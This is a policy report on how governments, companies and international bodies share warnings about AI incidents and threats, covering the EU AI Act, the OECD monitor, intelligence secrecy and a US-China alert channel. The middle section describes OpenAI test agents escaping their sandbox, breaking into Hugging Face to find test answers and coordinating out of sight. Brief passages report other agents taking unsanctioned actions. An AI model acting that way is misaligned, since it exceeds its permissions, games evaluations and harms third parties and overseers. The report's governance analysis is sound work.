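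The language model also sometimes applies the OECD's definitions loosely. Researchers at the security company Radware found a flaw in a ChatGPT tool that could have let attackers steal people's Gmail data, and OpenAI fixed it. Nobody confirmed that an attacker had used the flaw, so it fits the OECD's definition of a hazard. The OECD's entry, *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT Deep Research Agent Enables Gmail Data Theft*, nevertheless classifies it as an incident because of its "direct link to possible harm".

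Better software could fix duplicates and wrong labels, but not the bias that comes from relying on the press. Suppose two countries each have 100 AI incidents in a year, and journalists cover 20 of them in one country and two in the other. The first will appear to have ten times as many incidents. The OECD draws on what it calls reputable international news outlets, which probably favours events in countries where those outlets have reporters. Near misses are also less likely to make the news.

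Trends are hard to interpret for a similar reason. The OECD found that some themes now receive a smaller share of coverage than before, but a theme's share can fall even if the number of reports about it stays the same. If a theme has 50 reports a year while the total rises from 500 to 1,000, its share falls from 10% to 5%. Coverage may also fall because editors lose interest in a harm that has become common.

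The OECD's common reporting framework could bring in details that journalists do not have. Its mandatory questions include a description of the incident, and the OECD based the questions partly on its portal for product recalls. Recalls are a useful model because they start with a maker or regulator who knows about the defect, whereas the monitor has to wait for a journalist to report an incident. However, the framework does not oblige anyone to file a report.

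### Compulsory reports in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents even if journalists haven't heard of them. The rules for high-risk systems differ from those for the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk".

| | High-risk systems, such as software for hiring | General-purpose models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | The provider | The provider |
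| To whom | A national market surveillance authority | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline in the Act | 15 days at most; 10 after a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | "Without undue delay" |
| Deadline in the code of practice | Does not apply | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

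Article 26 of the Act also requires businesses that use high-risk systems to tell the provider about a serious incident immediately. The Commission's draft guidance interprets this as within 24 hours, according to the law firm Freshfields. The guidance tries to match the OECD's framework wherever possible (European Commission, 2025). Few of these incident reports are likely to arrive soon, because the EU has postponed the main duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or later.

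The rule for general-purpose models matters more for advanced AI. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that providers must also document incidents and possible remedies, and that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The Commission has published a standard form for these reports. *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* (Borak, 2026) explains that the AI Office has been able to demand access to models and restrict their sale since 2 August 2026. The office has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

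The AI Act's fixed reporting deadlines run from when somebody responsible becomes aware of the incident or of the AI's part in it. A company that monitors its models badly can therefore meet the deadline and still report long after the harm began. The Act's incident rules also cover only incidents that have led to harm. If a company's agents escape from a test but have not yet harmed anyone, the company does not have to report it under these rules, even though a warning would be most useful then. Wei and Heim, who studied nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, discuss near-miss reports and voluntary channels as ways to supplement compulsory reporting.

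Outsiders have trouble checking whether companies comply. In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to message each other. The OECD's 6 September entry, *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), reports more than 18,000 posts. OpenAI filed an incident report with the Commission, but a Commission spokesperson would not say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI reported without undue delay.

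Incident reports can leave the EU, but not automatically. National authorities must tell the Commission about serious incidents with high-risk systems. Article 78 of the AI Act then allows the Commission and member states to share confidential information with regulators in other countries if they have an agreement that protects it. Governments without such an agreement, which will usually be poorer ones, may not learn of an incident until it becomes public.

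### Private warnings

AI companies often know about a danger before governments do, and they can warn each other privately. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This could give a company time to protect its models before a new attack spreads. But governments are not members, and the Forum publishes too little about these exchanges for outsiders to judge how well they work. The UN panel lists the Forum among venues for discussion that it calls "thematic, partial and ad hoc".

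Computer emergency teams have exchanged warnings for much longer. The first began work at Carnegie Mellon University in 1988, after a self-copying program spread through the early internet. Most countries now have a national team, and many teams belong to FIRST, a worldwide association founded in 1990. Teams share details such as the internet addresses an attacker uses, so a team in one country can block an attack that started in another.

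These teams can handle an AI-driven attack on a computer network much like any other, but the traces of an attack may not be enough to identify the model that carried it out. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 actions and still could not identify the model. The teams also have no particular reason to notice a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice, because this involves no break-in.

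A warning may also contain only what is already public. On 21 July, ThaiCERT, Thailand's national computer emergency response team, told its readers about the Hugging Face break-in. Its notice, *Hugging Face, Major Open-Source AI Platform, Hacked by Automated AI Agent* (2026), relays what Hugging Face had published five days earlier and attributes the attack to an automated agent. Also on 21 July, OpenAI announced whose agent it was.

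### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had switched off some safeguards and was running the models in an environment meant to keep them off the open internet. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) described them as "hyperfocused" on solving it, and both companies said they saw no malicious intent by OpenAI or the models.

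OpenAI's first announcement left out most of the dates. Journalists reported many of them, mainly in Reuters' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission |
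| 27 June | A security alert leads OpenAI staff to the message board, but they let the test continue |
| 9–13 July | The agents attack Hugging Face, which detects and stops them |
| 16 July | Hugging Face tells the public, having already told the police |
| 18–19 July | OpenAI staff find signs in their logs that an agent has escaped |
| 20 July | The two companies speak for the first time, and the OECD's monitor has an entry |
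| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its agents were responsible, having already told the European Commission |
| 23 July | A White House official says President Trump's technology adviser has had a briefing |

The attack's start date depends on what counts as part of it. Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf told Reuters that the hack began on 11 July. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) gives 9 July, based on Hugging Face's later technical timeline.

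**Who noticed first** is also disputed. OpenAI staff saw the agents misbehaving about six weeks before the attack, but Hugging Face seems to have noticed the attack itself first. OpenAI wrote that its security team discovered the activity internally. Reuters' sources said the company realised its agent was responsible only after Hugging Face's post of 16 July. An OpenAI spokeswoman replied that the reporting contained several inaccuracies but did not identify them. Both accounts may be true, since staff could have found the evidence in their own logs after the post led them to look. Reuters could not establish what prompted the search.

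Hugging Face was unusually well placed to catch the agents. It uses AI to sort through its security alerts, and it had staff who could reconstruct thousands of actions in hours. Safeguards on commercial American models still blocked much of its investigation because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers, so the company used an open model from Z.ai, a Chinese developer, instead. A small business or a ministry without such expertise might not have noticed anything.

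OpenAI's review later found that the agents had also got into four accounts on four other services during the attack, and into a few more during other tests. OpenAI said it would notify the owners, which suggests that at least some of them did not know. Other organisations then disclosed cases of their own. On 30 July, Anthropic said that its models had hacked into three companies' systems during tests (Foo, 2026). On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute disclosed that agents running on one of the same OpenAI models had taken two unsanctioned actions in its own tests, according to a letter from Rep. Greg Casar's office. Some of that summer's rise in reported incidents may therefore reflect closer checking as well as more misbehaviour.

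**Governments learned of the break-in by different routes.** Hugging Face told the FBI before hearing from OpenAI, when it did not yet know whose agent had attacked. The FBI declined to comment, and Reuters could not establish whether it had opened an investigation. For five days after Hugging Face's post, any government could read that an autonomous agent had attacked an American company, but not who had built the agent. If the target had been a power grid, officials might have spent those days suspecting a foreign state.

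European Commission officials told reporters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed them privately before the incidents became public, and that they would decide whether to follow up more formally. If OpenAI first understood what had happened on 18 or 19 July, it told the Commission within three days, inside the code of practice's five-day limit for a serious cybersecurity breach. It is unclear whether the private briefing was a formal report. OpenAI said one of the models was an internal prototype that it never intended to release, and an EU law on products for the European market may not cover such a model. Another, GPT-5.6 Sol, went on sale the same month.

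The Commission is the only international institution that publicly confirmed receiving advance notice. The OECD recorded the break-in after the press had covered it. Eight days before the attack began, the UN panel warned that AI agents were already violating instructions, and that tests of single agents cannot reveal the risks that arise when many interact. The panel could not have known that OpenAI staff had already seen such behaviour. British government tests had shown that models like GPT-5.6 Sol could increasingly sustain long hacking operations, but those tests measured only what the models could do, and nobody outside OpenAI was monitoring what its agents were doing that week. Neither company's initial account mentions any role for the Network or the Frontier Model Forum.

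**The investigators mostly came from the private sector.** Hugging Face hired forensic specialists, and OpenAI worked with the security company CrowdStrike. OpenAI also let in two staff members of METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The three spent six days on OpenAI's premises, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They wrote that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed no information important to their conclusions.

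That is more access than outsiders usually get, but OpenAI had a say in what the investigators could publish. According to Redwood Research, the inquiry also covered only 26 June to 13 July, so it did not include what OpenAI's staff had seen in May. METR has since called for deeper independent investigations that would trace such behaviour to its causes in training. It accepts that these could take weeks or months, The Decoder reports.

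Greg Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, had less success when he asked OpenAI for its logs. OpenAI replied on 31 August without providing them, and a second letter from his office called the answer insufficient. Researchers at the start-up Parse published their own technical reconstruction on 25 September without waiting for OpenAI. OpenAI said their findings were consistent with activity it was already investigating.

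Philip Torr, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, thinks some companies may have been less forthcoming than these two, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI blames part of the problem on the lack of an established standard for disclosing unintended behaviour during training, testing or use. The OECD's framework and SC 42's work on incident reports could supply a common format. But a format would not have settled the harder question OpenAI's staff faced on 27 June, which was whether to report agents that were already misbehaving but had not yet attacked Hugging Face. To cover such cases, a standard would have to specify which warning signs a company must report before anyone is harmed.

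## Why do states withhold what they know about AI threats?

A government may withhold a warning about an AI threat because it fears losing a source, angering the company that supplied the information, teaching criminals a method of attack or damaging its own country's trade. A warning may also show a rival how advanced the country's models are. Some governments lack the legal power to share a warning or do not know whom to contact. Governments can reduce some of the risks by sharing only part of what they know, as the United States did in December 2026 after AI companies found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet.

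### Sources, methods and originator control

States often want to expose others' violations of international rules but hold back because doing so would also reveal their intelligence sources and methods. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson 2019) describes this problem for nuclear intelligence. The same problem could arise with AI if an intelligence agency learned from an intercepted call that a foreign laboratory's model had helped to design a pathogen. Publishing the intercept would alert the laboratory to the surveillance, but if the agency published only the accusation, other governments would have little reason to believe it.

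One proposed solution is an international body that can keep secrets. A state gives the body its evidence in confidence, and the body's experts analyse it and act on it without releasing it widely. Suppose a state values exposing a violation at 3 and keeping its source at 10. Publishing the evidence would certainly lose the source, so the state stays silent. If it can instead share the evidence with a body that has a 20% chance of leaking it, the expected loss is only 2, which is less than the gain of 3. With these values, the state will share as long as the chance of a leak is below 30%.

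The United States chose to share intelligence in February 1993, when it let the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) see satellite photographs of North Korea's nuclear complex in a closed meeting. The photographs helped to expose the problem, and the board demanded a special inspection, but North Korea refused.

Carnegie and Carson compiled data on intelligence disclosures and analysed all known cases of nuclear proliferation. After the IAEA became better at protecting intelligence, its members shared more and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell, according to a summary by PoliSciData, a political science site. Carnegie and Carson's book, *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020), also applies the argument to war crimes, trade and foreign investment. It draws on interviews and new data, according to the review *Briefly Noted* (2021).

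The nuclear findings are stronger evidence that confidentiality encourages sharing than that it reduces proliferation. The IAEA changed how it handled intelligence in the 1990s, when the Cold War had just ended and its inspectors were gaining wider powers, and nobody can count the facilities that are still hidden. The arrangement also gives leverage to states with good intelligence services, because they choose which violations to reveal. An AI body that worked this way might learn a great deal about the rivals of a few powerful countries but little about those countries themselves.

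Under originator control, a state that receives intelligence must get the supplier's consent before passing it to anyone else. The rule makes allies more willing to share, but it can also prevent a government that knows of a danger from warning the country that faces it. Consent is harder to get when a warning combines intelligence from several suppliers. If three suppliers must agree, and each independently says yes 80% of the time, all three will agree only about half the time.

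Governments defend this rule even when the secret is mainly embarrassing. In 2010, the Court of Appeal in London ordered the release of seven paragraphs on what American officials had told British intelligence about the treatment of a detainee, Binyam Mohamed. The British foreign secretary had argued that the United States might share less intelligence if Britain broke the rule, although an American court had already made similar facts public. The Justice and Security Act 2013 later restricted the courts' power to order such disclosures.

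### Commercial secrets

Many AI safety institutes can examine unreleased models only because the developers let them. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, warns that companies may tell an institute less if it mishandles their secrets or shares them too widely. The institute may not notice, since it cannot ask for information it does not know exists.

Each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. In the example above, the state shared only if the chance of a leak was below 30%. If each recipient has an independent 4% chance of leaking, telling one ally is safe enough. Telling the other nine members of the Network raises the chance of at least one leak to 31%, so the state keeps quiet. This favours sharing privately with one government over sharing with a larger group, even if every member is fairly careful.

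Thurnherr therefore proposes that the British and American institutes sort information by sensitivity. They would readily give the Network their evaluation standards, testing software, risk-management standards and proposed definitions of AI incidents. They would decide case by case whether to share capability forecasts, detailed evaluation methods and test results for models already on the market. By default they would withhold pre-release test results and detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies, though they might share these with a trusted ally.

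This is a sensible way to protect companies' cooperation, but it leaves out much of what threat monitoring needs. A country that receives only the standards and software can become good at testing released models and still get no warning before release. The Network's published guidance fits the least sensitive of Thurnherr's categories, which is probably one reason ten governments could agree on it.

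Thurnherr expects the balance to shift if governments gain the power to demand information, because their institutes will then depend less on companies' goodwill. The European Commission already has this power over providers of general-purpose models, but the AI Act's confidentiality rules restrict which foreign regulators the Commission can share that information with.

### Warnings that teach the attack

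If an institute publishes the exact requests that get past a model's safeguards, developers can block them, but criminals can use them until the developers do. Testing methods pose a similar problem. To find out whether a model can help with a cyberattack, testers have to draw that ability out of it, and Thurnherr points out that a thief with a copy of the model could use the same techniques. Leaked results can also lead a hostile group to research it would not otherwise have thought promising.

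Whether it is wise to publish a weakness depends partly on what it affects. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) published two new attacks. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and the other worked on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither affected any system in production, so other cryptographers could check the work without putting anyone's data at risk. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced that December were in cryptography already in use, and the companies withheld the details.

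### Blame, lost trade and the record of disease reporting

A government may also keep quiet because a warning would reflect badly on it. If officials reviewed a model before release and the model then caused harm, warning the public would mean admitting that their review had missed something. A warning might also lead other countries to block the product, which would hurt a company that pays taxes and employs people at home.

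The best evidence on this fear comes from infectious disease. The first known case of SARS dates from 16 November 2002, but China did not report the outbreak to the World Health Organization (WHO) until 11 February 2003, 87 days later. Governments then revised the International Health Regulations. The new version, which took effect in 2007, extends reporting from a short list of diseases to any event that may become an international emergency, and a state must notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing such an event.

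The revised regulations did not stop countries from penalising those that report. On 24 November 2021, South Africa told the WHO about the coronavirus variant later called omicron. The next day, the United Kingdom announced a ban on flights from six southern African countries, and by 28 November, 56 countries were reportedly applying travel measures, according to the WHO. South Africa's foreign ministry called this "akin to punishing South Africa for its advanced genomic sequencing". Dutch laboratories later found the variant in samples that predated South Africa's report, so South Africa had detected it quickly but was not the only country that had it.

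During the West African Ebola epidemic, nearly a quarter of the WHO's members imposed travel bans or other measures that the WHO had not recommended, according to the independent panel that reviewed the response in 2015. The regulations allow governments to go beyond the WHO's advice, but they must explain why if the measures significantly disrupt travel or trade. They face no penalty for a poor explanation. Ebola and omicron were exceptional emergencies, and reporting a small, familiar outbreak probably carries much less risk. But officials often have to decide whether to report before they know which kind of outbreak they have.

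Reporting has nevertheless become faster. In *Global capacity for emerging infectious disease detection* (2010), Emily Chan and colleagues analysed outbreaks that the WHO had described between 1996 and 2009. They estimated that the daily chance of discovering an outbreak nobody had yet noticed rose by 7.3% a year, and the daily chance of a first public report by 6.2%. Compounded over 13 years, these rates imply increases of about 150% and 120%. The study does not show how much of the remaining delay was deliberate, because poor laboratories and secretive ministries can both delay a report. Most of the period came before the revised regulations took effect, so the internet may have contributed more to the improvement than the regulations did.

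One rule in those regulations does make concealment less useful. The WHO can act on unofficial information and ask the government concerned to verify it, and that government must give at least an initial reply within 24 hours. On 31 December 2019, the WHO's office in China found a notice about pneumonia cases on the Wuhan health authorities' website. The WHO asked for information on 1 January, and Chinese officials provided some on 3 January. The reply missed the 24-hour deadline, but the WHO had been able to ask without waiting for China to notify it.

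An AI agreement could include a similar rule, so that a report from a journalist or a security company would oblige a government to answer questions. The rule would work less well for dangers inside a developer's laboratory, because an unreleased model may leave no trace that outsiders can find, whereas patients turn up at hospitals and travel abroad. Governments could also promise not to ban a product just because its home country has reported a fault. Experience with Ebola and omicron suggests that governments would struggle to keep such a promise once voters were frightened.

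### What a warning tells a rival

A warning that helps rival states protect their networks can also help them compete. If a government announces that an unreleased model from its country can find a new kind of software flaw, its rivals learn that such a model is possible and who has one. They may also learn which line of research to copy.

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) examines a similar trade-off. Arms control needs enough monitoring to show that each state is complying, but not so much that it threatens the state's security. Suppose a rival must see 60% of a data centre's records to trust that no forbidden training run took place, but seeing more than 40% would reveal how to copy the model or sabotage the site. No level of access would satisfy both states. If a tamper-resistant meter let the rival reach the same confidence from 30% of the records, they could agree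 on any level of access between 30% and 40%.

Coe and Vaynman find evidence for this trade-off in Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, great-power arms competition between the world wars, and the US-Soviet rivalry. Iraq had reason to fear UN inspections. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used them to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. Such spying is also a problem for Carnegie and Carson's proposed solution, because an international body may keep its secrets from the public and still let one of its members spy through it.

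The three cases show that the trade-off can undermine an agreement, but not how often it is the main reason states fail to reach one. It should be less severe for warnings than for arms treaties. A state that warns of a flaw in a widely available model does not have to open its data centres, because the recipient can test the model. If the warning concerns a secret model, the recipient has to trust the sender or ask for access that the sender will not want to give. A US-China channel for AI incidents would face this difficulty.

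American policy moved towards secrecy in 2026. In June, the administration reportedly told its AI testing body to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). The body had stopped publishing its research by November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). This may deny rivals some useful information, but it also deprives the many governments that cannot test the models themselves. Without the results, a rival may assume that American models are more dangerous than they are.

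### No legal basis and nobody to call

Sometimes officials want to share a warning but have no authorised way to do so. The International Health Regulations deal with this by requiring every state to name an office that the WHO can reach at any hour. AI has no worldwide equivalent. An official who discovers that a foreign model is leaking medical data might try the other country's AI safety institute, data protection authority, computer emergency team or embassy, and each might think another office is responsible.

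A legal basis for sharing can also lapse. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats with each other and the government. Congress let it expire at the end of September 2025 and took about six weeks to revive it. During that time, cautious company lawyers had a new reason to advise against sharing. Even when in force, the law doesn't cover information about other kinds of threats, such as evidence that a chatbot gives good advice on growing a pathogen.

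This barrier should be the easiest to remove, since governments would need a list of contacts and some agreements but wouldn't have to change their interests. They could also agree in advance on how to protect the information they receive.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses in part of the cryptography on which internet security depends. Each company had made its discoveries independently, while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the mathematics itself, not in programming errors that a routine software update could fix. They do not affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which rely on different mathematics and are meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers.

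The companies told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. According to an Axios report relayed in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026), private talks with the National Security Agency (NSA) and CAISI, the American testing body, had begun in the summer. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, but it is unclear whether all of them did.

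| Audience | What it received |
|---|---|
| US government | Private reports from the companies, in talks that began in the summer |
| Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | News of the discovery from its American partner, through classified channels |
| Operators of the most sensitive US networks | Advice on 2 December to speed up the move to post-quantum cryptography immediately |
| The public | Confirmation that the weaknesses exist and that the post-quantum standards are unaffected, but no algorithm names, methods or exact discovery dates |

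Britain's part in this illustrates how originator control works, since a second government vouched for the warning without revealing anything more about the attack. On 3 December, Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and related to algorithms in use. He would not name the algorithms, and said that questions about who had made the discovery and why the details were secret were "for NSA" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

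The warning was useful despite the missing details because organisations could already replace their old cryptography without knowing exactly how an attack on it works. Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward their own move to the new standards from several years away to the first half of 2027. The NCSC kept its existing timetable, under which the highest-priority systems should move by the end of 2030, but Whitehouse said the discovery should end any idea that the dates were optional. About 70% of British internet traffic already had post-quantum protection.

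Withholding the details also caused confusion. On 30 November, two days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on the cryptography meant to replace today's. The NSA then referred to recent discoveries without saying whether it meant this one. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the mixed messages left even cybersecurity experts struggling to judge the threat, while Bitcoin and other cryptocurrency prices plunged. Whitehouse distinguished the two findings on 3 December, and the companies did so two days later. The NSA could probably have made this distinction on the first day without helping an attacker.

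The secrecy may not last long. Two companies found weaknesses independently, which suggests that others could too. If a hostile state had a 10% chance of finding them in any given month, it would have a 52% chance of finding them within seven months, roughly when Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems. The companies cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Secrecy therefore helps only if defenders use the time, and those who don't know which algorithms are affected may spend some of it replacing the wrong ones.

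That disadvantage falls mostly on governments outside close intelligence partnerships. A ministry that received only the public statements could begin replacing its cryptography but would have trouble deciding which systems to update first. It also could not check the claim that the public faced no immediate threat. Allies shared the details through classified channels, and the companies' statement does not mention the Network or any other international body.

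### The secret American testing framework

The cryptographic findings were dangerous in themselves, which is a strong reason to withhold them. The US government has also withheld its rules for examining new models, though the argument for doing so is weaker. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in the summer of 2026 but did not publish it, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September. Protect Democracy, an American non-profit, sued to obtain it under the Freedom of Information Act, according to Allen's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026).

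On 30 October, the Trump administration refused to release any of the 30 records it had found on its AI testing framework, despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The records total 60 pages. They include the seven-page framework, dated 31 July, and a seven-page draft executive order. The other 28 identify the "trusted partners" that could use a model before its general release.

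The government gave several of the reasons for secrecy discussed above. It said disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause "grave damage to national security". It withheld the names of the trusted partners partly as confidential commercial information, because they came from customer lists that AI companies had submitted. It also relied on the 2015 cybersecurity law, which is meant to encourage information sharing.

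Some of this secrecy is reasonable. A list of which organisations have early access to a powerful model would help anyone who wanted to steal it, and detailed test thresholds could show developers how to stay just below them. It is harder to see why the government could not publish a single sentence about who submits a model, when, and to which agency. NIST has published detailed advice on how to test models, so the United States evidently does not regard all information about testing as dangerous.

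The secrecy matters to other countries because many of the models they use are American. Constantin relays Axios' claim that the NSA reviews unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. A foreign regulator cannot tell which models were reviewed, what the reviewers looked for or what they found, so if Washington issues no warning about a model, the regulator does not know whether it passed or was never tested.

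### Selective disclosure

In July 2026, the Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* proposed that evaluators share information by default and withhold only material that would help attackers or spoil a test. They would always state a test's purpose and method, the model and settings used, the limits of the result and any conflict of interest.

Evaluators would decide what else to share based on the audience. The public would get enough to understand the result. Trusted bodies, such as governments and the members of the Network, could receive more sensitive material under controls. Developers might need the full details of a vulnerability to fix it. For a test of whether a model helps with chemical weapons, evaluators would withhold the questions and answers from the public but explain how they created and checked them, perhaps with some harmless invented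 examples. They would also withhold a large share of ordinary test questions, because training a model on published questions makes its score meaningless.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, starts from the opposite default for tests of biological risk. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* also distinguishes between what to tell the public, what to tell trusted experts and what to keep private, but it recommends sharing information more widely only when there is high confidence that doing so is safe. The two approaches differ only when it is unclear whether sharing is safe, as with a chart showing which steps of a laboratory procedure a model explains well. Caution makes more sense for biology, where one mistake could be irreversible, than for most other subjects.

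Neither proposal settles who counts as trusted. Canada suggests the Network, but that excludes China, and nine recipients are still more likely to leak than one. The proposal also concerns test results, so it does not help a government that learned of a threat from a spy.

### Do the practical remedies work?

Computer emergency teams label their warnings under the Traffic Light Protocol, which is maintained by FIRST, their worldwide association. Red restricts a message to the people who receive it, amber to their organisations and clients, and green to the wider security community, while clear allows anyone to share it. The labels are quick to apply and mean the same thing in every country. Their wide use suggests they are practical but does not show that recipients always obey them. They have no legal force, so they work best among people who will need each other's help again and least well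 between rivals.

**A trusted intermediary** has better evidence behind it, including Carnegie and Carson's nuclear findings and an example from aviation. In 1975, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) invited pilots to report their own near misses, but it was also the agency that punished them. NASA, which cannot punish pilots, took over collecting the reports the next year. It removes the names, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the pilot reports promptly. NASA has since received more than two million reports.

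This shows that people will report their own mistakes if a body that cannot punish them collects the reports and a regulator promises leniency. It is less clear that governments would. A pilot needs that promise from one agency, but a country that reports a dangerous model would need it from every government that might ban the model. An intermediary for AI warnings would also need experts who could check claims and systems that its own members could not break into.

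Sharing **the conclusion without the method** is the easiest remedy, and it worked fairly well in December 2026, but it depends on trust in the sender. A company could supply some proof by repeatedly recovering messages that an outsider had encrypted with a small key, which would show that its attack worked without explaining how. However, the test would reveal which algorithm was weak and how strong the attack was, and a government worried about rivals might object to disclosing either.

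The remedy also depends on whether defenders can act without the details. They could in December, because replacing the old cryptography protects against the attack whatever its method. A warning that "some models can be talked out of their safeguards" is much less useful, since a developer cannot block a method without seeing it. The sender then has to share the method with at least the developer, and if the developer is in a rival country, the sender may prefer to say nothing.

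## Can rival states warn each other of an AI incident?

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents, but have published no rules for using it. American and Soviet naval officers exchanged warnings for years under an agreement that specified what to report and to whom. The United States and China have a poorer record, since Chinese officials left American calls unanswered in three crises between 1999 and 2023.

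### From Beijing in May to Shenzhen in November

The idea came out of President Trump's visit to Beijing in May. Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that month that the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Quartz (2026) reported, however, that China wanted technical discussions rather than political ones, and that in July it was still deciding which ministries to send.

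On 20 September, Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. The AI talks were part of trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he did not explain how it would work (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*).

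Xi then made a state visit to Washington. The White House announced the results late on 25 September in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's State Council published its own version the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| | White House | State Council |
|---|---|---|
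| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agree on its establishment |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so both names should cover the same technology. The Chinese text does not use the new term, although the White House said the two sides had agreed to use it (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The difference is minor, but vocabulary is normally the easiest thing for states to standardise. Each government devoted a single sentence to the channel.

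In a speech on 10 November, Bessent described the channel as a direct way for either government to notify the other swiftly of a serious incident involving its own models. He said the two sides also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would be notable, since China is outside the Network. China's public summary did not mention testing, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

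Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The Chinese foreign ministry said they had agreed to map out an action plan for a stable relationship, but gave no details or timeline (AsiaOne, 2026, *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand*). The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in decisions that use military AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither side has explained how this agreement will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

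The two governments have therefore not told the public which incidents require a warning, how soon it must be sent, who answers it or what the recipient may do with it. They may have agreed on some of this privately, and a channel between two governments can work under private rules. But an AI company that does not know the rules cannot tell which events its government needs to hear about.

### Three crises in which China did not answer

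On 7 May 1999, during NATO's war against Yugoslavia, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The United States said it had chosen the wrong building because of faulty maps, an explanation China did not accept. A direct telephone line had linked the two presidents for a year, but Jiang Zemin did not speak to Bill Clinton until 14 May.

On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the 24 Americans made an emergency landing on the island. American diplomats spent hours trying to reach someone in the Chinese government who would talk to them.

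The two defence ministries set up their own telephone line in 2008. On 4 February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. China refused, and its defence ministry later said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

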